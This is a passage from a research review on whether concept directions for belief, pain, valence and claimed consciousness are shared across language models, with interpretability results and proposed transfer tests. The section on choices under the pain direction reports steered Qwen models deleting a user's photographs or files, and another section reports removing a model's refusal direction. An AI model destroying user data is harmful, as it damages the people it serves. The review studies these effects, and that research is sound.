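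One such subspace, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot, holds the colour. A subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief changed answers about the real colour almost as well, so the value slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality. Another subspace, which they call a router, sits at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. When they copied the router's content from a text about a different object in a different colour, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the original object to be, and never to the colour from the other text. Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

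They found this arrangement in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models. They also trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the colour words, and it classified colours as believed or real with perfect accuracy, even though the value slot there doesn't make the selection. A transferred probe that worked at those words therefore wouldn't show that the second model separates belief from reality in the same way.

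The router may not be specific to belief. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it to others, including beliefs, paintings and the past. It scored 0.71 to 0.89 in three models, on a scale where 0 is a random subspace and 1 is full control. A direction that looks like "belief" could therefore represent something closer to "not the actual situation". The models have only about 3 billion parameters and the texts stated the beliefs outright, so the result may not extend to beliefs that a model has to infer from what a character saw.

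The study also suggests that the mean difference is a poor choice for transfer here. In Qwen2.5 3B, swapping activations along the mean difference between the two contexts changed the answer 58% of the time, the same rate as along a random direction. Swapping along a learned direction changed it 88% of the time, and swapping within a learned four-dimensional subspace changed it every time.

### What a transfer test would look like

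A search of the preprint literature found no experiment that carries a probe for characters' beliefs from one model to another. The multi-model results above are all replications. Zhu, Bortoletto, Li and their colleagues trained new probes in each model, and Steele and colleagues searched for new subspaces. Prakash and colleagues copied activations only between runs of the same model. Replicating a mechanism, though, is stronger evidence than replicating a probe, because many different computations could make a probe succeed but few would make a model answer "beer" in the copying experiment.

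To test whether two models share a router, a researcher could find it in model A and carry the whole subspace to model B. If the columns of $R_A$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span A's router, and $Q$ is an orthogonal map from A to B fitted on unlabelled stories, then the carried subspace is $R_B = QR_A$. She would then run B on two texts and replace part of the first activation, $h$, with the same part of the second, $h'$:

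$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R_B R_B^\top (h' - h)$$

An orthogonal map suits this test because the swap both reads from and writes to the subspace, and the rules for carrying probes and steering vectors agree only for orthogonal maps. This assumes that B's activations have at least as many dimensions as A's. If the carried subspace is in the right place, the swap should make B switch between the believed and real colours in its own text. The comparisons are B's own router, a random subspace, and a subspace carried by a map fitted on mismatched texts.

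The lookback allows a more specific test. The researcher takes the pointer for "first drink" from A, maps it into B, and inserts it while B is answering a question whose answer is the second drink. If the pointer works in B, B should output the first drink in its own story. If B outputs the drink from A's story, the map has carried over the word rather than the pointer. She should use the same kind of story in both models, since the subspaces can change with the dataset.

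Success in either test could still reflect a general ability to track who has what, or to distinguish what a painting shows from what is real. To test for something more specific to belief, a researcher would need to transfer the part of the mechanism that uses what each character saw. A model needs that part to work out that Noor is wrong about the milk, but not to report the colour of a cup in a painting.

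## Do pain, suffering and consciousness have directions that models share?

Tagliabue and colleagues computed the pain direction separately in each of their 25 models, which range from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, and none of the study's nine appendices maps one model's direction into another. The result is therefore a replication, and what it implies about a shared concept depends on what their method identifies.

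### The recipe for a pain direction

The researchers wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe painful situations: physical pain, psychological pain such as grief, social pain such as humiliation, moral injury (having to act against one's values) and cognitive pain (long confusion or repeated failure). The other five are controls: fear, anger and disgust, things going badly in the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral statements. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon.

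They then took the mean difference between the pain sentences and the controls and, much as Xing and colleagues did with their emotion vectors, removed from it the directions that account for half of the variation among the controls. They did this with a natural-language version of the sentences and a version that follows a rigid template. The first gave the AUC of 0.93 to 1.00, and the second gave 0.87 to 0.98. Scores on sentences left out of the fitting were nearly as high. The 11 base models did about as well as the 14 tuned ones, and the smallest models did about as well as the largest. The direction therefore probably comes from learning to predict text rather than from training as an assistant.

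The pain direction also looks distinct from fear and from general unpleasantness, but the recipe guarantees much of that. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for unpleasantness and one for hurt. Pain sentences average (2, 2), three of the control categories, including fear, average (2, 0), and the other two average (0, 0). Relative to the neutral sentences, pain is (2, 2) and fear is (2, 0), so their cosine is 0.71. Relative to the average of all the controls, (1.2, 0), pain is (0.8, 2), and its cosine with fear falls to 0.37. The controls vary only along the unpleasantness axis, so the cleaning step removes that axis and the cosine falls to zero.

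The real directions behave similarly. With the study's method, the natural-language pain direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. Building all the directions against neutral sentences instead raises these to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain evidently has a lot in common with other unpleasant states, and the published direction is what remains after most of what they share is removed. Comparing pain directions between models therefore requires the same baseline in both.

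Sadness is harder to separate from pain. It was not among the five controls, so the recipe did not subtract it. The sadness direction has a cosine of 0.38 with the pain direction, so some of what the 25 directions share may be sadness rather than pain.

The direction might instead detect injury. In every model, 100 test sentences about people who are injured but feel no pain scored below the pain sentences but above the controls without injuries. The pain sentences scored between about +0.7 and +0.9 standard deviations, and the sentences about painless injuries between about −0.4 and +0.3. The direction therefore responds somewhat to injury, but much more strongly when the injury hurts.

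The researchers also computed a table of cosines among ten directions in each model, including those for pain, fear, sadness and numbness, and then averaged the tables over the models. Correlating one model's table with another's would show whether the two models place pain similarly relative to the other concepts.

### Worthlessness more than bodily pain

Adding the natural-language direction while a model completes a neutral sentence, such as one about putting something in a drawer, has a similar effect in all 25 models. At low strengths, the models write about vague discomfort. As the strength increases, they write about being worthless, unloved or a failure, and at the highest strengths most of them repeat themselves or write nonsense. They rarely mention the body. Even the template direction, which corresponds to words such as "burning" when projected directly onto the vocabulary, mostly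 produces statements about worthlessness or being overwhelmed.

Ferrara found much the same in Llama 3.1 8B. None of his 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. At about the strength used in the original study, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". In five of those nine, the words appeared in lists of options the model had made up, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy".

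So if models share this direction, it may be closer to feeling like a failure than to what most people mean by pain. Tagliabue and colleagues define pain broadly enough to include both. They suggest bodily pain may be less useful for a language model to represent, or less common in its training text.

### Harm to the model, or a topic?

The main evidence that the direction concerns the model itself comes from the 420 short conversations. Averaged over the 25 models, conversations in which the user mistreats the model score +0.43 standard deviations, neutral ones −0.35, and ones in which the user is suffering −0.60. Mistreatment scores above the user's suffering in all 25 models. Of the 21 kinds of conversation, those involving gaslighting score highest, and those with a user in physical pain, for example from a kidney stone, score lowest, below casual chat.

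A developer who released a version of Qwen3.5-4B with the direction removed disagrees with this reading. According to Ferrara, the developer argues that the direction signals only the topic of pain, because directions built from first-person and third-person sentences are nearly the same and insults aimed at the model do not activate it. Ferrara tested both claims in three other models.

| Model | Cosine, first- and third-person directions | First-person score relative to third-person | Layers where harm to the assistant scores highest |
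|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 2.1 times | 3 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 2.0 times | 6 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.63 | 1.9 times | 15 of 64 |

The first two columns show that the direction mostly, but not entirely, represents pain in general. Relative to the controls, first-person pain sentences score about twice as high as the same sentences in the third person. Pronouns explain only a little of this difference, since the direction separated first-person from third-person pain sentences with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for first-person and third-person control sentences.

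For the last column, Ferrara took 20 insults and threats and presented each in three ways: as addressed to the assistant, as about to be said to a coworker, and as said to the user by their partner. He rebuilt the pain direction at every layer. Harm to the assistant did register, contrary to the developer's claim, and scored higher than the other two framings in some early and middle layers. From the middle of each model onward, harm to the coworker or the user usually scored higher. A pain direction transferred between two badly chosen layers could therefore still detect pain sentences but lose whatever it encodes about who is hurt. The differences between the three models may not be reliable, since they rest on 20 sentences and one framing per target.

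Word choice does not explain the contrast between mistreatment and user suffering in the original conversations. When Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote harsh lines so that users insulted themselves instead of the model, for example changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", scores fell by 0.39 to 0.51. Kind remarks addressed to the model scored −0.03, so being addressed is not enough to produce a high score. Averaged word vectors, which separate pain sentences from controls fairly well, gave a gap between mistreatment and user suffering of −0.44 to +0.30, compared with +1.03 in the language models.

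However, the gap does not seem to depend on which role the model plays. The researchers swapped the roles, so the assistant spoke all the lines, and measured the activation where the user was about to reply. Mistreatment still scored +0.46 and the other speaker's suffering −0.52. The gap also remained when they introduced the next speaker as a nurse, a talking dog or a talking teapot. It shrank to about a fifth of its size when the same lines became dialogue between two characters in a book.

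These results best fit a third account, in which the direction tracks whether someone has just hurt the next speaker. A model that predicts text needs this information to write a plausible reply, whether or not it represents itself. The researchers list this among several accounts they can't rule out, partly because they don't know whether the models took on the assigned characters. If this account is right, two models could share the direction without either representing its own pain.

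### Injected pain that models do not report

Ferrara tested whether a model can detect that someone has added the pain direction to its activations. He used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and the same Qwen model with the original study's fine-tuning, which had stopped it from denying that it has feelings. He added a direction for pain, sadness or fear while the model processed a neutral task and generated its answer. Then he asked the model whether anything had changed and, if so, what.

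Adding the direction also changes the model's answer to the task, so the model might report correctly just by rereading that answer. Ferrara therefore asked each question twice, once with the direction added again to the earlier turn and once with only the altered text. If the model's reports are based on the state itself, they should be more accurate when the direction is added again.

The models almost never named an emotion with the state present when they had failed to name it from the text alone. The 52,920 reports cover 108 combinations of model, wording, strength and emotion. In 106 of these combinations, this never happened, so the rate there is likely below 2.5%. Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference at about the original strength, where the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

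A probe on the activations just before the model's report distinguished added pain from added sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered text alone. The probe only has to recognise which of several known vectors the researcher added, though. In Llama, a similar probe distinguished seven conditions, including a direction for the ocean and a random direction, with about 99% accuracy. The result shows that the added vector leaves a trace at the point where the model forms its report, but not that the trace works as pain does.

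After fine-tuning on 80 tasks, all three models could report the trace, identifying the condition correctly on 40 new tasks. But this ability was narrow. Ferrara also trained Llama and Qwen to report six directions, including pain but not sadness, and then added the sadness direction. Qwen labelled it pain in every trial and Llama in 80% of them. In both models, sadness was closer to pain than to any other direction used in training.

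### Choices under the pain direction

The evidence that the pain direction leads models to choose harmful options comes only from the Qwen family. In one of the clearest comparisons, Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the model deleted the photographs in 83% of trials under the pain direction, in 10% under sadness and never without steering. Ferrara's replication found 83% for pain and 16% for sadness. When the other button did nothing, the rates in the original study were closer, at 75% for pain and 59% for sadness.

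These choices may not reflect a preference. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. The order of the buttons' descriptions also affected the choices. In a version where one button relieves pain but deletes the user's files, Ferrara found that Qwen2.5 32B pressed it in 67% of trials when its description came first and in 9% when it came second.

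We learn less from removing the direction. Tagliabue and colleagues removed it from all 25 models and gave them the conversations that had scored highest for pain. Only the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B replied differently, treating some of the hostility as a joke. The other models already answered hostile users without any sign of distress, so the removal could change little.

### Hidden valence and choice

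A broader direction, separating pleasant from unpleasant states, affects choices in several model families. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built this valence vector from first-person passages about states such as contentment, relief, dread and frustration. Each model wrote short descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the text through the model again, adding the vector only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

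The words are identical with and without steering, so the vector can affect the choice only through the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that a transformer consults when it processes later ones. Berg and Kaiser measured the effect as the change in the model's relative preference for the steered zone $S$ over the unsteered zone $U$:

$$\Delta m = \log\frac{p_{\text{steered}}(S)}{p_{\text{steered}}(U)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{unsteered}}(S)}{p_{\text{unsteered}}(U)}$$

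In all models except Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, pleasant steering made the zone more attractive and unpleasant steering made it less so. The effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid, so the vector does not simply make a name more likely to appear. With the two questions combined, the vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models.

As with the pain direction, the effect probably does not depend on a state of the model's own. The researchers rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering during Maya's visits moved the model's choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during the model's own visits. It also changed predictions about Sam, who had been to neither zone. The models seem to treat the valence as a property of the place that is relevant to anyone who has to choose.

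One experiment comes close to carrying a direction between models. Berg and Kaiser took a valence vector from the final version of OLMo 2 32B and used it in three versions saved earlier in training. They didn't need to map the vector from one version to another, because valence vectors computed at the different stages had cosines near 1. But the hidden effect on choice was very small in the base version and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Almost exactly the same direction can therefore have very different effects in two models. Because all four versions come from one line of training, the experiment doesn't show whether separately trained models would share the vector.

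The valence and pain directions also have different effects. OLMo 2 32B was given a tool that cancels the steering, and used it on about 35% of turns under strong steering toward unpleasantness and about 7% under random directions. When Tagliabue and colleagues ran this test on the same model with their pain direction, the model used the tool on 2% to 5% of turns, less often than under random directions. The two sets of runs are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the pain direction is not simply a stronger version of unpleasantness.

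### Pain and pleasure in a number game

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) studied how Gemma 2 9B responds to promises of pain and pleasure. The model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. Some prompts add that picking 3 will bring pain, others that picking 2 will bring pleasure, at a stated intensity. The model picks 3 when the prompt mentions neither, but rarely does when the prompt says 3 will bring pain.

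A linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts with an AUC of 1.00 from the first two layers on, but it was scored on the same prompts it was fitted to. The published templates give 36 different prompts, and the model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe could perfectly separate almost any two groups of them.

For comparison, Bianco and Shiller tried to separate the prompts by counting words, which gave an AUC of 0.741. A word count should also reach 1.00, because one group of prompts has the word "pain" wherever the other has "pleasure". The raw score was 0.259, worse than guessing, and they reversed it to get 0.741. The baseline was probably fitted badly, so its lower score is weak evidence that the activations capture anything beyond vocabulary. Bianco and Shiller conclude only that the distinction is accessible in the activations, and accept that wording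 could explain it.

Their steering results are also weak. At layer 15, the difference between the model's scores for "2" and "3" was 1.25 without steering. A very strong push towards pleasure raised it to 2.19, and an equal push towards pain lowered it to −0.31. Small pushes did almost nothing, and at layer 13 the effect was reversed. A direction designed to favour "2" had a far larger effect. The researchers did not compare these results with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to pain and pleasure.

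### A vector for claiming to be conscious

For consciousness, researchers have so far looked mainly at what models assert about themselves. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, used 3,096 prompts with responses released by Chua and colleagues. In some responses the speaker affirms being conscious, and in others it denies this, for example by saying that as a language model it is not sentient. The consciousness vector is the mean difference between the two groups at the last token of the text. Kim and colleagues computed it separately in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, so this too is a replication.

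They then added the vector and asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how much of a mind various things have. In another condition, they removed the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The table gives averages over the three models, with ratings by 500 people in the United States for comparison.

| What is rated | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People |
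|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Nature, except animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | |

The models' ratings of themselves rose partly because the researchers kept only the layers and steering strengths that raised such ratings by 2 to 7 points on a separate set of questions. The other rows are more informative. Steering also raised stated belief in God and in life after death, while in separate tests the models' accuracy at reasoning about other people's minds did not change. The researchers conclude that safety training suppresses both models' claims about themselves and a broad tendency to see minds in things.

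There is good reason to doubt that the vector represents a concept of experience. Such a concept should help a model distinguish things that have experiences from things that don't. The unmodified models do this to some degree, with average ratings from 1.88 for technology to 7.00 for humans. After steering, all the averages lie between 6.82 and 7.54, so steering nearly erases the distinction. A general push towards agreement, or towards answers around 7, would produce a similar pattern. Asking the steered models to rate traits unrelated to minds, such as durability, would help to separate these explanations.

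The examples used to build the vector support the same conclusion. They differ in what the speaker claims, not in whether anyone in the text is conscious, and the denials resemble stock phrases that assistants learn in training. Removing the refusal direction had about half the vector's effect on the models' ratings of themselves, which suggests the ratings depend partly on what models have learned not to say. In Llama 3 8B, instruction tuning also widened the average angle between the consciousness vector and the direction for safe responses, from 94° to 100°. The change is small, but it would be expected if training teaches a model to treat claims of consciousness as unsafe.

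A vector closer to the concept would come from texts that differ in whether someone is having an experience, such as stories about patients who are awake or under anaesthesia during an operation. Without one, a successful transfer would be hard to interpret. Tagliabue and colleagues found that stock denials of feelings are common across model families, so a vector transferred from Llama to Gemma could work because both models learned to talk about themselves in the same way.

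## How can a shared concept be told apart from two layers that are alike as a whole?

If a single rotation lined up everything in a layer of model A with a layer of model B, a fear direction from A would work in B after the rotation, but so would directions for elephants, the past tense and the colour red. The transfer therefore wouldn't show that the two models represent fear any more similarly than they represent elephants.

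To learn about fear in particular, a researcher has to transfer comparable concepts with the same map. If fear transfers about as well as those concepts, the similarity of the two layers explains the result. If it transfers better, the two models may represent fear more similarly than they represent most concepts. If it transfers worse, they may represent fear differently even though the layers are similar overall.

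A similarity score for the two layers, such as CKA, can't replace this comparison. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of how language models learn grammars, notes that CKA is a global statistic that does not identify which features two models share. If each layer's variation were spread evenly over 50 axes and the layers matched on all but one, CKA would only fall from 1 to 0.98, even if the unmatched axis were the one for pain.

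### One rotation for thousands of words

The best evidence that whole layers agree comes from Murphy and Brostow, whose elephant vector changed what another model identified in a photograph of a dog. They used a method called the Jacobian lens to compare the directions that make a model produce particular words.

At the last layer, the direction that most promotes a word $t$ is its unembedding vector $u_t$. (Murphy and Brostow adjust this vector slightly for the model's final rescaling step.) To find the matching direction at an earlier layer $\ell$, they measure how small changes there affect the last layer, at the same position and later ones, and average the result over many texts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, and the word's vector at layer $\ell$ is

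$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the later layers double any change to the first and pass on any change to the second as it is. If the unembedding vector for "dog" is (1, 1), the vector for "dog" at the earlier layer is (2, 1), because a change to the first number doubles before it reaches the output.

Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They then used a chance-corrected version of CKA to compare how each pair of models from different families arranges the words. The average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the last layer. When they shuffled the words in one model, the average score was 0.002.

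Some of this agreement comes from the unembedding vectors, which score 0.64 by themselves. Giving the layers random weights while keeping the trained unembedding vectors lowered the score to 0.57, so the trained layers add a good deal. Word statistics explain little of the agreement, since the score was still 0.72 after the researchers removed what they could predict from word co-occurrence and a set of static word vectors.

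They also tested whether a rotation can carry vectors for words it was not fitted on. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors for 300 others that shared no stem with them. Halfway through the models, adding a carried vector made the intended word the most likely one 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the target model's own vector.

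The side effects of steering are a stricter test. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured how each push affected about 2,500 other words, then correlated the carried vector's side effects with those of the target's own vector. With a rotation, the correlation was 0.78 halfway through the models and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78. The rotation's correlations were therefore about 92% of the best linear map's, which does not mean that it kept 92% of the native steering effect. Adding a rescaling of each model's axes to correct for unequal variation closed most of the gap.

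These vectors are for producing words, and a direction that promotes "afraid" is not necessarily the one that represents a frightened character. Murphy and Brostow ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to mental-state concepts. They computed mean-difference vectors for seven character traits from the replies of four instruction-tuned models, then transferred them between models using a rotation fitted on activations for single words, excluding the words for the traits. Across 12 ordered pairs of models, the transferred vectors had on average 57% of the effect of the target model's own vectors (uncertainty range 38% to 78%). A pain vector that recovered 57% through such a map would therefore do no better than the average character trait.

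Broad distinctions may also transfer more easily than fine ones. In another experiment, the researchers transferred word vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Two-thirds of the rise in the intended class's score was shared with closely related classes, as if a vector for one breed of dog had also raised the scores of other breeds. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. A transferred pain vector could similarly capture mostly unpleasantness in general and little that is specific to pain.

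### How context moves a concept

Layers could agree about words in isolation and still disagree about what happens to a word in context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this in 23 base models from six families. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and into five others, one of which asked about the feelings a word evokes. The displacement of a word $w$ is the difference between its activation in one of these prompts, $\tau$, and in the neutral one, $\tau_0$:

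$$\phi(w,\tau) = h(w,\tau) - h(w,\tau_0)$$

No single direction describes these displacements, since the main one accounts for only 7% to 15% of their variation. Hu and colleagues therefore used the displacements of other words to predict how a held-out word would move. If $s_j$ is the cosine between the displacements of $w$ and another word $w_j$ in model A, the prediction for model B is

$$\hat\phi_B(w,\tau) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi_B(w_j,\tau)}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

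For instance, suppose the displacement of "grief" in A has a cosine of 0.9 with that of "sorrow" and 0.1 with that of "carpet". The predicted displacement of "grief" in B is then a weighted average of the displacements of "sorrow" (90%) and "carpet" (10%) in B.

With Qwen2.5 7B as model A, the predictions for Llama, Ministral and Gemma models were consistently better than chance, both for how far each word moved and for how its direction differed from the average. Predictions with shuffled weights were close to chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that models share a geometry of how context changes concepts, but their baselines don't rule out a simpler explanation. If words with similar meanings move in similar ways within each model, the predictions would work as long as the models agree about which words are similar. Using weights based on the words' similarity in the neutral prompt would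 test this.

Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 with ratings of concreteness). "Belief" was the most abstract of 40 words in a related experiment, so "carpet" or "road" would be an unfair comparison concept for it. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also agreed more closely with Qwen2.5 32B about displacements, although some of these models were smaller versions of Qwen2.5. A transfer of the concept of pain between two strong models should therefore be compared with other transfers between the same two models.

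### Why the scores disagree

CKA scores for whole layers range from about 0.2, for small models from different families reading passages of web text, to above 0.8. The table lists some choices that differ between studies.

| Study | What each item is | Corrected for chance? | CKA between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergence Without Understanding* | Last token of a reasoning problem | No | 0.88 in earlier layers, 0.27 in later ones |
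| Murphy and Brostow, activations | Average over texts ending in a given word | Yes | 0.76, or 0.88 with extreme values clipped |
| Murphy and Brostow, word vectors | Direction that promotes a given word | Yes | 0.78 |
| Hu and colleagues | A word in a given context | Yes | Above 0.7 for most pairs |

**Sample size and width.** Ordinary CKA is above zero even for unrelated data. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two models' activations are independent and vary equally along all $d$ dimensions, the squared covariances between them add up to $d^2/(n-1)$ on average for $n$ texts. Dividing by the corresponding totals for each model with itself gives a chance score of about

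$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n-1+d}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance score is 0.80 for 1,024 texts and 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their chance score is lower, but the model's width alone isn't enough to calculate it.

**Bias correction.** The inflation comes mainly from the diagonals of the tables of inner products. Each diagonal entry is an activation's inner product with itself, which is positive in both models whether or not they have anything in common. The usual correction sets the diagonals to zero and then recentres the other entries. If $r_i$ is the sum of row $i$ of model A's table $K$ without its diagonal, and $T$ is the sum of all the rows, each entry off the diagonal becomes

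$$K'_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{r_i + r_j}{n-2} + \frac{T}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

Model B's table is changed in the same way, and CKA is computed from the new tables. Unrelated data then score about zero, sometimes slightly below.

**Dominant dimensions.** *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer it examined has a few coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B. In some layers, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variation.

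When one direction carries 90% of the variation in each model, CKA is almost exactly the squared correlation between those two directions. It will be near 1 if both respond to the same texts and near 0 if they don't, whatever the rest of the layer represents. To avoid this, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five coordinates with the most variation before computing CKA. Cosine similarity can be distorted in the same way. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that a single coordinate substantially inflated the similarity between negation directions for different languages in two Gemma 3 models. In Qwen and Llama, removing the largest coordinate changed the average cosine by at most 0.002.

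Two models can look more alike when their activations are averaged over many texts than when they are compared on single tokens, because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to each text. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of the variation in single activations is common to both models and the rest is unrelated noise. After averaging over 100 texts per concept, the common part makes up 92% of the variation. Both figures are correct, but the higher one applies to concepts averaged over contexts and is only weak evidence of how similarly the models process any particular sentence.

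Standard measures can also give misleading scores when a model stores several features in overlapping directions, according to work cited in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026).

### Measuring chance by shuffling

Since the chance score depends on so many choices, Gröger and colleagues estimate it from the data. They shuffle the texts in one model, so that each activation in A is paired with one for the wrong text in B, and recompute the score. After 200 or more shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

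$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50. The same problem affects measures of how well a rotation fits. Murphy and Brostow's rotations had a fit of 0.77 out of 1 in late layers, but rotations fitted on mismatched words reached 0.40. On the calibrated scale, 0.77 would be roughly 0.6.

Searching for the best pair of layers raises the score further. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average. The shuffled version must therefore repeat the whole search, with the same shuffle for every layer, and use its own highest score.

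Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise with size. Agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 with ability. The agreement expected by chance is only 10 in 1,023, regardless of the models' width. But the distances to the neighbours did not agree across models.

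This result is about convergence between vision and language, so it doesn't conflict with the high scores between language models, which Murphy and Brostow, and Hu and colleagues, had already corrected for chance. It does suggest some caution about emotion, because two models could both place fear next to surprise but at different distances.

Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the groups. If a set of emotion stories covers 100 topics, a full shuffle breaks the match between topics as well as the match between emotions. A high calibrated score might then only show that both models distinguish the topics. Shuffling the emotions within each topic avoids this.

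### A test for one concept

Calibration shows whether two layers are alike. To find out whether pain is shared more than other concepts, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. **Fit one concept-blind map.** She fits it on unlabelled texts with high coverage of the pain direction, and chooses the layers before she sees any results for pain.

2. **Choose matched controls.** She picks 20 or more unrelated concepts and finds their directions with the same method and the same number of texts. They should resemble pain in how common their words are, in the length of their mean differences, and in coverage. A short mean difference contains proportionally more noise, so it will transfer worse even if the models agree perfectly. Abstractness and the strength of the native direction should match as well. Lan and colleagues' chance tests for emotion features lacked such a comparison with equally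 well-matched groups on other subjects. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) has a useful format for the results. It carries steering vectors between text and images within single models, and lists recovery for emotion beside age, size, colour and four other concepts.

3. **Add near neighbours.** For pain, the obvious one is sadness. She tests whether the carried pain direction can tell pain from sadness, and whether a carried sadness direction detects pain just as well. She needs similar pairs among the controls, such as two kinds of animal, because fine distinctions probably transfer worse for every concept.

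4. **Map random directions.** She draws them in model A, carries them through the same map, and scales them to the length of the carried pain vector. Random directions drawn in model B would not reveal a map that sends everything towards a few sensitive directions there. Syed also used a direction at right angles to the real one, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong model. He counted an effect as specific only if each control had less than half of it. That is lenient, since a control with 49% of the effect would pass, so it is better to publish the controls' scores in full.

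5. **Shuffle the labels.** Refitting the map on mismatched texts shows whether the transfer depends on a real correspondence between the models. Shuffling which texts count as painful before computing the direction shows whether it depends on pain.

6. **Remove the general component.** Pain has a lot in common with other unpleasant states. If the columns of $G$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span what these states share, the remainder of the pain vector is $v' = (I - GG^\top)v$. She computes $G$ separately in each model from the same texts, then carries A's remainder and compares it with B's. She does the same for each control, using states or objects related to it. Xing and colleagues' separate injection of the parts inside and outside a shared subspace follows a similar logic.

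7. **Score probing and steering separately.** Sadeghi and Becker's results show why. Probe recovery was much the same for every pair of models, at 81% to 91%. With directions partway between the best probe and the mean difference, steering recovery was 63% to 85% for sentiment. For truthfulness, it was close to 100% in three transfers and only 40% to 50% in the other three. Probing alone would have hidden these differences.

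### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the carried pain probe recovers 80% of the native probe's performance. Thirty matched controls recover 78% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. To compare pain with the controls, the researcher computes

$$z = \frac{r_{\text{pain}} - \bar r}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/m}} = \frac{80 - 78}{5\sqrt{1 + 1/30}} \approx 0.4$$

where $r_{\text{pain}}$ is the recovery for pain, $\bar r$ and $s$ are the controls' average and standard deviation, and $m$ is the number of controls. If the controls are roughly normally distributed, about a third of such concepts would do at least as well as pain. The transfer worked, but nothing about it is specific to pain.

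The table compares this with two other possible results. All the numbers are invented.

| Recovery for pain | Controls | $z$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% ± 5 | 0.4 | Pain transfers like other concepts |
| 93% | 78% ± 5 | 3.0 | The models agree about pain more than about most things |
| 62% | 78% ± 5 | −3.1 | The models may represent pain differently |

In the first case, mapped random directions and the mismatched map might recover less than 5%, which would suggest that the 80% depends on a real correspondence. If the carried sadness direction recovered 74% when used to detect pain, most of the success might be due to unpleasantness. At telling pain from sadness, the native probe might have an AUC of 0.90 and the carried one 0.62, a recovery of 30%. If the controls' near-neighbour tests averaged 32%, the distinction between pain and sadness would transfer between the models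 about as well as other fine distinctions.

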